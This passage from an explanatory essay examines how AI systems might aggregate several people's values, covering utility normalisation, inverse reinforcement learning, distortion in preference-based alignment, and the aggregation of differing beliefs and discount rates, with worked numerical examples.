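| Theory S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

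When only two options are available, normalising reduces each theory to a vote for the option it prefers. B beats A with 0.7 of the credence, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.6. These results form a Condorcet cycle, even though we started with full utilities.

Normalising once, over every decision that might arise, avoids the cycle. It also allows some decisions to matter more than others within a theory, so a lie can matter a great deal to a follower of Kant and very little to a utilitarian. But it requires a probability for every set of options the chooser could face. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors suggest using the chooser's most basic prior beliefs and concede that people will often have little idea what these imply. They are trying to define what makes a choice correct, which is a fair aim for philosophy, but designers of an AI system would still need a method they could run.

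Armstrong's objections to variance concern the same list of options. Adding an exact copy of plan X to Ana's and Ben's original options lowers the implied k from 1.424 to 1.407. That doesn't change the winner here, but it could in a closer case. Variance also changes if we split one situation into two that differ only in something nobody cares about, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal. Neither change affects range normalisation, because copies leave the best and worst options where they were. Armstrong was surprised by how well this crude method did. But it avoids the problem of copies only by ignoring everything between the extremes, which is also what caused the problem in Sophie's case.

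### What people would pay

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets most of these methods as dividing your utility by how much of it you would give up elsewhere to make all the decisions yourself. If the decisions would otherwise be made by a nemesis who wants the worst for you, this gives range normalisation. If they would otherwise be random, it sets the gap between the average option and the best one to 1. Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities.

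This explains what happened when W was added to the list. Ana's nemesis would now pick W, so she would give up five times as much utility to keep control, and the rule divides her utilities by a number five times as large. The amount each person would give up is measured in their own utility, so setting these amounts equal assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose.

One reader of Armstrong's earlier post suggested instead treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. This provides a real external unit and would work tolerably well for people with similar incomes. But a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so equating their dollars gives the poor person's values too little weight. The method also fails for a moral theory in which money has almost no value. Scaling up the theory's values until a dollar counted as much as it does for everyone else would hugely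 inflate the weight of everything else in the theory.

### A fact about values or a rule of fairness

Suppose Fay and Gus share an office. Fay slightly prefers bright lights, but bright lights give Gus migraines. With only two options, range and variance normalisation both make Fay's preference as large as Gus's, so the options tie. If normalisation measured how strong their preferences really are, a migraine would be no worse for Gus than dim light is for Fay, which hardly anyone would believe. So normalisation fails as a measurement in the cases where we know most about the people involved.

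It works better as a rule of fairness, particularly if it covers many decisions. Suppose Fay and Gus disagree about five decisions, each with two options. On his own scale, Gus cares 10 about the lights and 1 about each of the others. Fay cares equally about all five. If we equalise their average variance over the five decisions, Gus's stake in the lights is about 2.2 times Fay's, and his stake in each of the others is about 0.2 times hers. He gets dim lights and she gets her way on the rest, which looks like a good bargain between colleagues.

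But suppose that all five decisions affect Gus's migraines. He now cares 10 about each. On an interval scale, this is the same as caring 1 about each, so all five are ties. Normalising over many decisions preserves how a person's stakes vary between decisions but discards how high they are overall. This disadvantages people who have a great deal at stake in everything, such as the very ill.

Equal ranges can also be unfair in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman about expensive tastes. If one person is fully satisfied by cheap food and another only by caviar, range normalisation gives the first person's cheap dinner and the second's caviar the same value. It is not obvious that the first person should have to accept that comparison when they share a food budget.

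There are still good reasons to adopt the rule in some settings. People can exaggerate how strongly they feel, and a group may not want the member with the most intense preferences to decide everything. When nobody has trustworthy evidence about intensity, equal influence is a reasonable default, for much the same reasons as equal votes. When there is good evidence, as with the migraines, ignoring it requires a justification.

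The appeal to fairness is weaker for moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors themselves raise the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and they disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. Their stronger reason for normalising is that it protects against fanaticism. Someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism might give her remaining credence to a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories share a unit for the value of a life, she is almost never permitted to lie, even to save billions of people. Normalisation prevents this, but it would also limit the influence of a theory that was right about how much was at stake.

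## Whether the strength of values can be learned from behaviour

Normalisation is an attempt to find a common unit within people's utility functions, but people's behaviour may already show how strongly they care. Someone who walks ten extra minutes every evening to pass through a park seems to care more about greenery than someone who does so only now and then. If a system could learn this by watching people, it could add up their values without anyone having to choose the multiplier k for Ben.

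### How inverse reinforcement learning works

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as inferring an agent's objective from its actions. Suppose a system has to learn Ana's values from her walk home. There are four steps:

1. Describe the situation as a set of states (the places Ana can be), the actions open to her in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next state.
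2. Record her policy, which is how often she takes each action in each state.
3. Assume a behavioural model, a rule that links rewards to actions. The simplest is that she always acts so as to get the highest total reward.
4. Search for a reward function under which the model predicts the recorded policy.

The total reward is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

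Usually more than one set of rewards fits the same behaviour. Suppose the road takes 15 minutes and the park 25, each minute has a reward of −1 for Ana, the greenery has a reward of g, and there is no discounting. She takes the park, so g is at least 10, but it could be 11 or 1,000. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since all routes would then be equally good.

This uncertainty often does no harm when only one person is involved, because a robot guiding Ana home can go through the park whether g is 11 or 1,000. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data the same. Most kinds of data are enough to find one person's best policy in the same environment. Adding rewards across people requires more information, because the result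 also depends on how much better Ana's best option is than her second best.

### Which ambiguities a sum survives

One kind of ambiguity is harmless even for a sum. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ana gets a bonus for arriving somewhere and loses it when she leaves. Suppose her reward is 0 for reaching the park and 10 for walking home from there, and γ is 0.9. The whole walk is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the park has a potential of 5 and the other places have none, the two rewards become 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 10 − 5 = 5, and the walk is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. A potential at the starting point would shift every route's total by the same amount. The best policies therefore stay the same, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

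If the system learns a shaped version of Ana's reward and a differently shaped version of Ben's, their sum is

R_Ana + R_Ben + γ(Φ_Ana + Φ_Ben)(s′) − (Φ_Ana + Φ_Ben)(s).

This is the true sum, shaped by the sum of the potentials, so it has the same best policies as the true sum. The argument requires Ana and Ben to have the same discount factor.

Doubling Ben's reward function leaves his best policy unchanged but can change which policy is best for the summed rewards. The system cannot learn which version of his function is right by watching him act optimally, however long it watches. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to adding learned rewards for this reason in *Policy Aggregation*.

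The problem is worse when the system knows only each person's best policy. Ana picks plan X from the shared budget, and Ben picks Z. Ana's choice fits utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for X, Y and Z, but it also fits 10, 9 and 0. Ben's fits 0, 4 and 7, or 0, 6 and 7. X has the highest sum with the first pair of functions, but Y beats it by 15 to 10 with the second. Y wins in both cases after range normalisation, but the problem remains because the choices don't determine how much Ana and Ben value Y. Utilities of 10, 1 and 0 for Ana and 0, 1 and 7 for Ben would lead to the same choices, and Y would then come last even after normalising.

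The results of Skalse and colleagues lead to the following comparison.

| What the system observes | Changes to a person's reward that it can't detect | Effect on a sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy actions, with a known level of noise | shaping | none in the same environment |
| Preferences between lotteries over sequences of events | shaping, rescaling | the weights shift |
| Error-free comparisons of sequences | at least rescaling, sometimes any change that keeps the order | the weights shift, and middling options may move |
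| Only the best policy | any change that leaves the same actions best | the combined policy can change even if the scales match |

Records of actions (the first and last rows) also don't show how much a person values each possible outcome of an action. Suppose Ana takes a shortcut that is muddy on half of all days. Her choice depends on its average value, say 5. The shortcut could be worth 0 to her when muddy and 10 when dry, 5 either way, or −10 when muddy and 20 when dry. If the path were always muddy, its value would be 0, 5 or −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, its learned value in the new environment could be anything. This is a particular risk for a system acting for a group, because the group's compromise may lead to situations that none of its members demonstrated.

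### Carelessness and weak preference

In the first row of the table, noisy behaviour provides more information about the strength of preferences than perfect behaviour does. Someone who never errs picks the better of two options whether it is better by 1 or by 100, so her choices don't show the size of the gap. If she sometimes errs, she will do so more often when the options are close, and we can infer the size of the gap from how often she errs. In the standard model, she picks the better option with probability σ(β × gap), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how consistently she follows her preferences.

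However, we have to know β to recover the gap. Suppose Ana picks X over Z 88 per cent of the time, and Ben picks Z over X 73 per cent of the time. If β is 1 for both, Ana's gap is 2 and Ben's is 1, so X has the higher sum. But if Ben was tired and answered with a β of 0.25, his gap is 4 and Z has the higher sum. More observations of Ben can't distinguish these cases, because his choices depend only on the product of β and the gap. Assuming that everyone has the same β is therefore a choice about how to weigh one person's gap against another's, and it gives more weight to people who are careful or decisive.

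We could try to measure carelessness separately by asking questions with an obvious answer, but the results would still depend on how much people care about the outcome. If Ben often fails to pick $10 over $5, he is presumably not paying attention, but he may also be rich enough not to care about the extra $5. To rule that out, we would need to know how much money matters to him compared with how much it matters to Ana.

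The behavioural model can be wrong in ways other than its value of β. Most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often false. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the learned reward, though better models reduced them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a system can't learn the model and the reward together from behaviour alone, because even a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out degenerate solutions. For example, a man who always takes the cake could love cake and always choose what he likes most, or hate cake and always choose what he likes least. We reject the second explanation because we bring assumptions about people to what we see. Designers need such assumptions too, and to combine values they need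 one about how people compare with each other.

### Averaging errors and averaging conflicts

Averaging learned rewards is right when everyone is estimating the same thing, like the friends who guessed how much Ana would enjoy Norway. If each person's learned reward equals one true reward plus an independent error of typical size s, the mean of n people's rewards has an error of about s/√n, so averaging a hundred people's rewards makes the error ten times smaller. Alamdari and colleagues cite work in which Ritesh Noothigattu and others treat people's reward functions as noisy copies of a shared one and try to find the best policy for the shared one.

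Now suppose that 70 per cent of people value an answer at +1 and the rest at −1, and that these are their real values. The mean is 0.4. Asking ten thousand people instead of a hundred would measure that mean more precisely, but wouldn't make it a better estimate of what any of them thinks. The 0.4 is a policy, reached by counting heads and treating everyone's feelings as equally strong. Whom the researchers recruit also matters much more here, because a different mix of people produces a different policy, whereas any honest sample would do if everyone were estimating the same thing.

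Asking the same people again can show whether a disagreement comes from errors or a real conflict. If it comes from errors, people will give answers that contradict their own earlier ones, whereas in a real conflict they will disagree with each other in the same way each time. Many datasets don't allow this check because each person answered only once or nobody recorded who gave which answer.

Even a single person can give conflicting evidence. Alice says that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. The available flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively. From her words, a system learns a penalty of 9 per hour and 1 per dollar, and from her bookings it learns the reverse. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) use this example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* to ask what the system should believe.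 Bayes' rule, the textbook answer, multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence. The product is close to meaningless if one source is interpreted using a wrong model, because every candidate reward is then extremely unlikely according to at least one source.

Averaging the two rewards would give a penalty of 5 for each hour and each dollar. The assistant would then book the five-hour flight for $2, with no sign that the choice was uncertain. But the two-hour flight for $6 is best at some intermediate trade-offs, where an hour is worth between $1.33 and $3. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the assistant to keep a spread of possible rewards and check with Alice before booking.

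They want this spread, first, to allow each source to be right about some features and wrong about others and, second, to cover all the trade-offs between the two sources. Third, when both sources lead to the same behaviour, the spread should give that behaviour high probability. Fourth, it should give roughly equal probability to the behaviours that the two sources recommend. The third demand conflicts with the first two, because both sources may be wrong in the same way. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, finds rewards that fit behaviour in between what the two sources recommend, and it balanced these demands well in a toy environment.

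This makes sense for Alice, because she can resolve the doubt by answering a question. But Ana and Ben could answer every question about the budget and still want different plans.

### People who know that a system is learning from them

People could also answer dishonestly. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is, so the person has good reason to teach it well. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people. Each person first demonstrates what she wants, and the robot then maximises an aggregate of the rewards it has inferred, such as their sum.

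Suppose a household robot divides its time between the garden and the kitchen by averaging what Ana and Ben demonstrate. Ana wants it to spend 50 per cent of its time in the garden, and Ben shows it 10 per cent. If Ana honestly shows it 50 per cent, it will spend 30 per cent of its time there. If she shows it 90 per cent, it will spend the 50 per cent she wants.

No design removes this problem completely. A method is straightforward if everyone has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to the case where the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later. They show that a straightforward method without randomness then either allows only two possible outcomes or lets one person choose the outcome. Allowing randomness adds little more than the option of choosing among such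 methods at random.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, show that a person can quickly work out the best exaggeration to use against one widely used family of learning methods, even in large problems. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, partly by sending it extreme messages.

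The remedy in that paper is to learn from behaviour that matters to the people themselves. If Ana has to do the gardening that she demonstrates, pretending to want 90 per cent means many hours of extra work. Suppose she gives her own reward during the demonstration a weight of c, compared with 1 for what the robot does later, and that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. In the simplest case, with one action each, a lie reduces her weighted reward from the demonstration by at least c and increases her reward from the robot by at most M, so she should be honest if c is greater than M. A smaller c also helps. In a vote among three people over three options, a third of the possible utility functions left room for manipulation when voting had no direct consequences, and only a ninth did when c was 1.

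This is a good reason to prefer records of real work and real purchases to questionnaires. But the guarantee is strongest when people get most of what they value through their own actions, which is when the robot matters least. The guarantee also doesn't provide a common unit. In one version of the game, people pull levers with different payoffs, and the robot sees which lever each person pulls but not the payoff. Fickinger and colleagues make the sum across people well defined by assuming that each person's payoffs add up to 1, which is another normalisation rule.

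### Voting over policies

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing people's rewards by having people vote on policies. Each person's learned reward ranks all policies from best to worst, and the ranking stays the same if we double the reward or add a constant. There are infinitely many policies, so we can't find a policy's rank by counting the policies below it. But each policy determines how often each action happens in each state, and these frequencies make it a point in a geometric shape. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less.

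For the shared budget, the policies are all the lotteries over X, Y and Z, which form a triangle. Ana prefers Y to the lotteries in half of the triangle, and Ben prefers it to those in four sevenths. A Borda count adds these shares, giving 1.07 for Y and 1 each for X and Z, and no lottery scores higher than Y. Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change these scores.

Other voting rules also carry over. One lets any x per cent of the people rule out x per cent of the policies. Another, quantile fairness, picks a policy that each person prefers to at least a certain share of the alternatives, with that share made as large as possible. It looked especially appealing in the experiments. The Borda version is hard to compute exactly, but integer programming makes it practical.

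The drawback is that the result depends on the list of options, as it does with normalisation. If we add plan W, the disaster for Ana that nobody would choose, the triangle becomes a solid, which adds many lotteries that might produce W. Ana prefers Z to 71 per cent of this larger space, whereas she preferred it to none of the triangle. The winner is then a lottery with a 65 per cent chance of Y and a 35 per cent chance of Z.

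### What a win rate hides

Language models learn mostly from comparisons between pairs of answers, often only one from each person. Suppose 32.4 per cent of people favour answer y over y′ by 4, and 67.6 per cent favour y′ by 1, on a scale that they share. Under the logistic model with β at 1, a person in the first group picks y 98.2 per cent of the time, and a person in the second picks it 26.9 per cent of the time. The overall share for y is

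0.324 × 0.982 + 0.676 × 0.269 = 0.50.

A reward model would give the two answers equal scores, as if everyone were indifferent, even though the average advantage of y is 0.324 × 4 − 0.676 × 1 = 0.62.

The logistic curve flattens out, so a preference four times as strong raises the chance of picking an answer only from 73 to 98 per cent. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen under any rule for turning strengths into probabilities that isn't a straight line. If we asked one person the same question many times, we could work back from her 98 per cent to a gap of 4. But when each person answers once and we pool the answers, we can't tell a few people with strong preferences from many with weak ones.

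### How much welfare this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone follows the logistic model with the same β, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

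With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

B = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning, which looks for the policy that no other policy beats, achieves a distortion of exactly B. Standard reward learning, which here picks the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most B². For large β, the distortion of standard reward learning is at least about β, which is twice the lowest achievable distortion.

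| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | B, the distortion of Nash learning | B², the upper bound for standard reward learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because their mistakes are what carries the information about strength.

An example shows why B is a limit for every method. Let β be 5, and suppose a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer then wins very nearly half of its comparisons, and changing the size of the minority very slightly makes it exactly half. All the others tie with each other. Since every comparison is an even split, no method can do better than guess which answer is special. If there are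 many answers, the guess will almost always be wrong and give an average utility of 0.08. The special answer would give 0.2, which is 2.5 times as high.

The proof that Nash learning achieves B is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and β is ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Writing U for average utility, it follows that for any two answers

P(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)),

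where P(x, y) is the share of comparisons that x wins. The same holds for policies. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. If we put the Nash policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y, the left side is at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the Nash policy. That factor is B.

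In practice, developers also keep a model close to its starting point during training. Nash learning's guarantee still holds relative to the best policy that is equally close, but the distortion of standard reward learning can then grow exponentially with β. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, nearly everyone loves answer c, gets a little from a and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Almost all the comparisons set a or b against c. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. If the original model almost never produces c, training can't make c much more likely, which leaves a choice between a and b. Training therefore favours b, which is worthless to almost everyone.

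This requires the compared answers to be very unlike those the model usually gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines this mismatch for the case where training caps the rewards, and describes the standard method in its subtitle as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

Losses in realistic data can also be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, in which the person always picked the higher-rated coffee, so B is infinite. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided the welfare that the best fixed lottery over coffees would give the group by the welfare it actually got. For the worst-served group, this ratio was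 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with a coffee picked at random. Training on everyone had raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. With their own method, which can use different lotteries for people in different groups, the ratio was 1.08. They also show that within a group whose members share a favourite, the distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate, provided that the model is allowed to always give that favourite.

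All of these figures depend on a common unit across people. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β and the same range from 0 to 1, and the coffee study treats identical ratings from different people as equal. Someone who thinks that average utility has no meaning will not care whether the distortion is high or low.

### Asking for more than one comparison

Those who accept the unit can try to solve this by asking each person more than once. Suppose we ask the people who were split between y and y′ the same question twice. If everyone were indifferent, half would repeat their first answer. In this example 72 per cent would, so the disagreement is real. But we still couldn't tell which side cares more, because the figures would be the same if the intense minority favoured y′ instead of y. A third round would distinguish the two cases, because 32 per cent of people would choose y all three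 times and only 26 per cent would choose y′ all three times.

People remember their answers, so asking the same question again may just produce the same answer. Researchers therefore ask about different pairs and assume a structure that connects them, for instance that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Halpern and colleagues report that in such models, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how types of people are distributed in the population. A designer could then maximise the sum or product of people's utilities, or the utility of the worst-off. One comparison per person is not enough to apply a rule that favours equality, even in a simple case. If one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, each wins half the time, so the comparisons don't show which is more equal. Asking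 people to pick the best of three answers gives almost complete information under similar assumptions.

The extra comparisons help only if the method keeps track of who made them. Gölz and colleagues prove that B remains a lower bound, however many comparisons each person makes, for any rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. Nash learning and standard reward learning are both such rules. They pool everyone's comparisons and so discard the pattern within each person's, which contains the information about strength.

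Response times are another source of evidence, and software can record them without asking any more questions. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better for them, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. But some people are quick at everything, so to compare Ana's two seconds with Ben's five, we would need to know how fast each usually decides. We would also need to know whether Ben is slow because he cares little or because he is thinking hard about something that matters to him.

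## Whether one fixed combination can hold when beliefs and patience differ

Suppose a system has learned Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale, and everyone accepts equal weights. Adding the two functions still works only if Ana and Ben agree on the probability of each outcome, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes. If the same sum is to guide the system both now and in ten years, they must also discount the future at the same rate. People often differ in both respects.

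### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most real decisions don't come with known chances. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to cover them. In his version, a person's choices reveal both a utility function and a set of probabilities. The natural way to extend Harsanyi's theorem would be to combine people's probabilities and utilities separately, then maximise the expected result.

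Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their values. They proved that if such a group adopts any belief all its members share, and never picks an option when everyone expects another to be better, then its beliefs must copy one member's. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a related theorem of his own. Under some technical conditions, a group that meets Savage's conditions and prefers whatever all its members prefer must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under a stronger form of unanimity, no such group ranking exists.

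Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with a duel. Two men can fight or call it off, and each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so a group that weights the men equally can't prefer the duel, whatever it believes about their chances. Even if the group adopted the first man's odds, it would have to give him about 98 per cent of the weight to prefer the duel.

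Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because the two men agree on what to do for reasons that contradict each other. In his own example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away the country's old way of life, and others because they expect that way of life to survive. Mongin argues that a shared preference matters only because of the reasons behind it, and here the reasons conflict. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all back a two-thirds rule, because each side expects to have two thirds of the votes.

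Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, two people will agree spuriously about infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

### Counting only agreement about shared odds

Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening unanimity. Their condition requires the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members also agree on the chance of each outcome under both options. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so the group rejects the duel.

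The condition about indifference also settles how to combine beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the chance of rain is one half, but the group thinks it is higher. Suppose also that the group prefers outcome x to outcome y. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between "x if it rains, otherwise y" and "y if it rains, otherwise x", because they think each gives an even chance of x and y. The group prefers the first, which breaks the condition. So when everyone gives an event a probability of one half, the group must too, and the rest of the proof builds the weighted sum from this. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so a group may rely mainly on Ana's forecasts while counting her interests and Ben's equally.

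The condition can still mislead a group whose members know different things. Mongin gives an example with an urn, to which we add numbers here. A tenth of the balls are white. Ana and Ben each draw one, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If both have drawn white balls, each knows that the total is even only if the other's ball is also white, so each says 10 per cent. Any average of their answers is 10 per cent, but someone who knows how they reasoned can tell that both drew white balls and that the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this kind of case, known as "complementary ignorance", as an objection to the weaker condition. The problem disappears if Ana and Ben tell each other what they drew, so the condition is much safer once people have pooled their information.

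Vaguer beliefs don't necessarily help. Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who find a range of probabilities plausible and call one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of some event between 20 and 80 per cent. A reform would give Ana 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Ben the reverse. Neither will say that leaving things alone is at least as good as the reform, because Ana expects 10 from the reform at 80 per cent and Ben expects 10 at 20 per cent. But the reform lowers their total by 40 either way. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if the group has to withhold a judgement whenever all its members do, it must ignore somebody's values, even when everyone has the same range of beliefs.

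### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Another approach keeps full unanimity, judged by each person's own beliefs, and gives up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, developed it for people or countries deciding whether to share an AI system or build rival ones. Each party would use its own beliefs to compare the shared system with the alternatives, so Critch asked which policies are Pareto optimal by those beliefs. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after every possible history of observations and actions. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy raises one party's expected utility without lowering another's.

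The principals can also toss a coin between policies, so for every Pareto-optimal policy there are weights w₁ and w₂ for which it maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is the expectation by the first principal's beliefs and E₂ by the second's. Each expectation is a sum over possible histories, in which the probability of a history multiplies the utility expected after it. After a history h, the system must therefore choose the action a that maximises

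w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Here Pⱼ(h) is the probability that principal j gave in advance to the observations in h, given what the system did, and the system makes its later choices by the same rule. So the system uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal. It also updates the weights after each new observation o:

new wⱼ = old wⱼ × Pⱼ(o | h).

This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but it shifts influence towards the principal who predicted the evidence better, rather than belief towards the hypothesis that did. If the principals have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

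Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the theorem with a robot that divides a cake between two people, here called Ana and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ana is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Ben is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

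| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Sum with fixed weights of 0.5 | Sum after seeing a red cake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to Ana | 30 | 0 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| All to Ben | 0 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |

The robot gives a red cake to Ana and, by the same reasoning, a green one to Ben. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from sharing. With fixed weights, the colour can affect the robot's choice only by breaking ties, and Critch and Russell show that even then at least one of them expects 20 or less.

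Influence can shift quickly. If each day Ana gave a 60 per cent probability to what the robot then saw, and Ben gave it 50 per cent, her weight would be about 237 times his after thirty days.

### Whether people would stand by the bet

Ana and Ben have in effect made a bet in which the winner gains influence over the robot. Both have reason to accept it at the start, since each expects to do better than by sharing. Critch and Russell also worry that countries that can't agree on a shared system would race to build their own, leaving less time to make them safe. A policy that looks better to every side could help prevent such a race.

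But their agreement is spurious, like the duellists'. Whatever the cake's colour, it is worth 40 in total if they share it and 30 if one of them takes it all. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose that a change should count as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. The cake bet fails this test because Ana would prefer it to sharing only if the chance of a red cake were above two thirds, and Ben only if it were below one third.

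The loser may also want to back out after seeing the cake. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement depends on the principals still upholding it after the bet is settled. People might also misreport their beliefs to get better terms. The theorem assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. If Ben has seen evidence that Ana hasn't, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him.

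The bet is easiest to defend between well-informed parties who have compared their evidence, still disagree, and are each free to refuse it. It is much harder to defend for a system that serves the public. People with poor access to information would lose influence over everything the system does, including how it treats them, even though being wrong about the colour of a cake or next year's economy doesn't make someone's interests matter less.

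If people trusted the system's forecasts more than their own, they could avoid the bet by adopting them. They would then share one set of probabilities, and fixed weights would be enough. Pitis (2023) argues in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that when the system knows more than the people it serves, a bargain based on their own beliefs wastes that knowledge. But shared forecasts don't remove differences in patience, which are Pitis's main subject.

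### Why patience changes the weights

Suppose Ana's yearly discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and a system gives them equal weights today. In today's sum, a benefit Ana will receive in five years counts for 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 of its size, and one Ben will receive then counts for 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. The plan for year five therefore weights Ana over Ben by about 19 to 1.

Suppose the system will have to choose in year five between a project worth 10 to Ana and one worth 30 to Ben. Today it plans to choose Ana's, because after discounting hers counts for 5.9 and Ben's for 0.9. If it averages again in year five, with equal weights, it compares 10 with 30 and chooses Ben's. Ana's project still leads by 8.1 to 7.5 with two years to go, but Ben's leads by 15 to 9 with one year to go. The plan therefore reverses before year five, even though nobody's preferences have changed and no new information has arrived.

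This happens because averaging the weights given by two different discount factors doesn't produce a constant discount factor. The average weight on a benefit is 0.7 after one year, 0.53 after two and 0.43 after three, so it falls by 30 per cent in the first year but by only 19 per cent in the third. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that only discounting by the same factor at every step guarantees that plans never reverse.

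Pitis proves that the problem isn't peculiar to averaging. The theorem concerns prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and it has four conditions:

- Each person's preferences, and the group's, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- They are also dynamically consistent. If two plans begin with the same action, today's preference between them matches tomorrow's preference between what remains of them.
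- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
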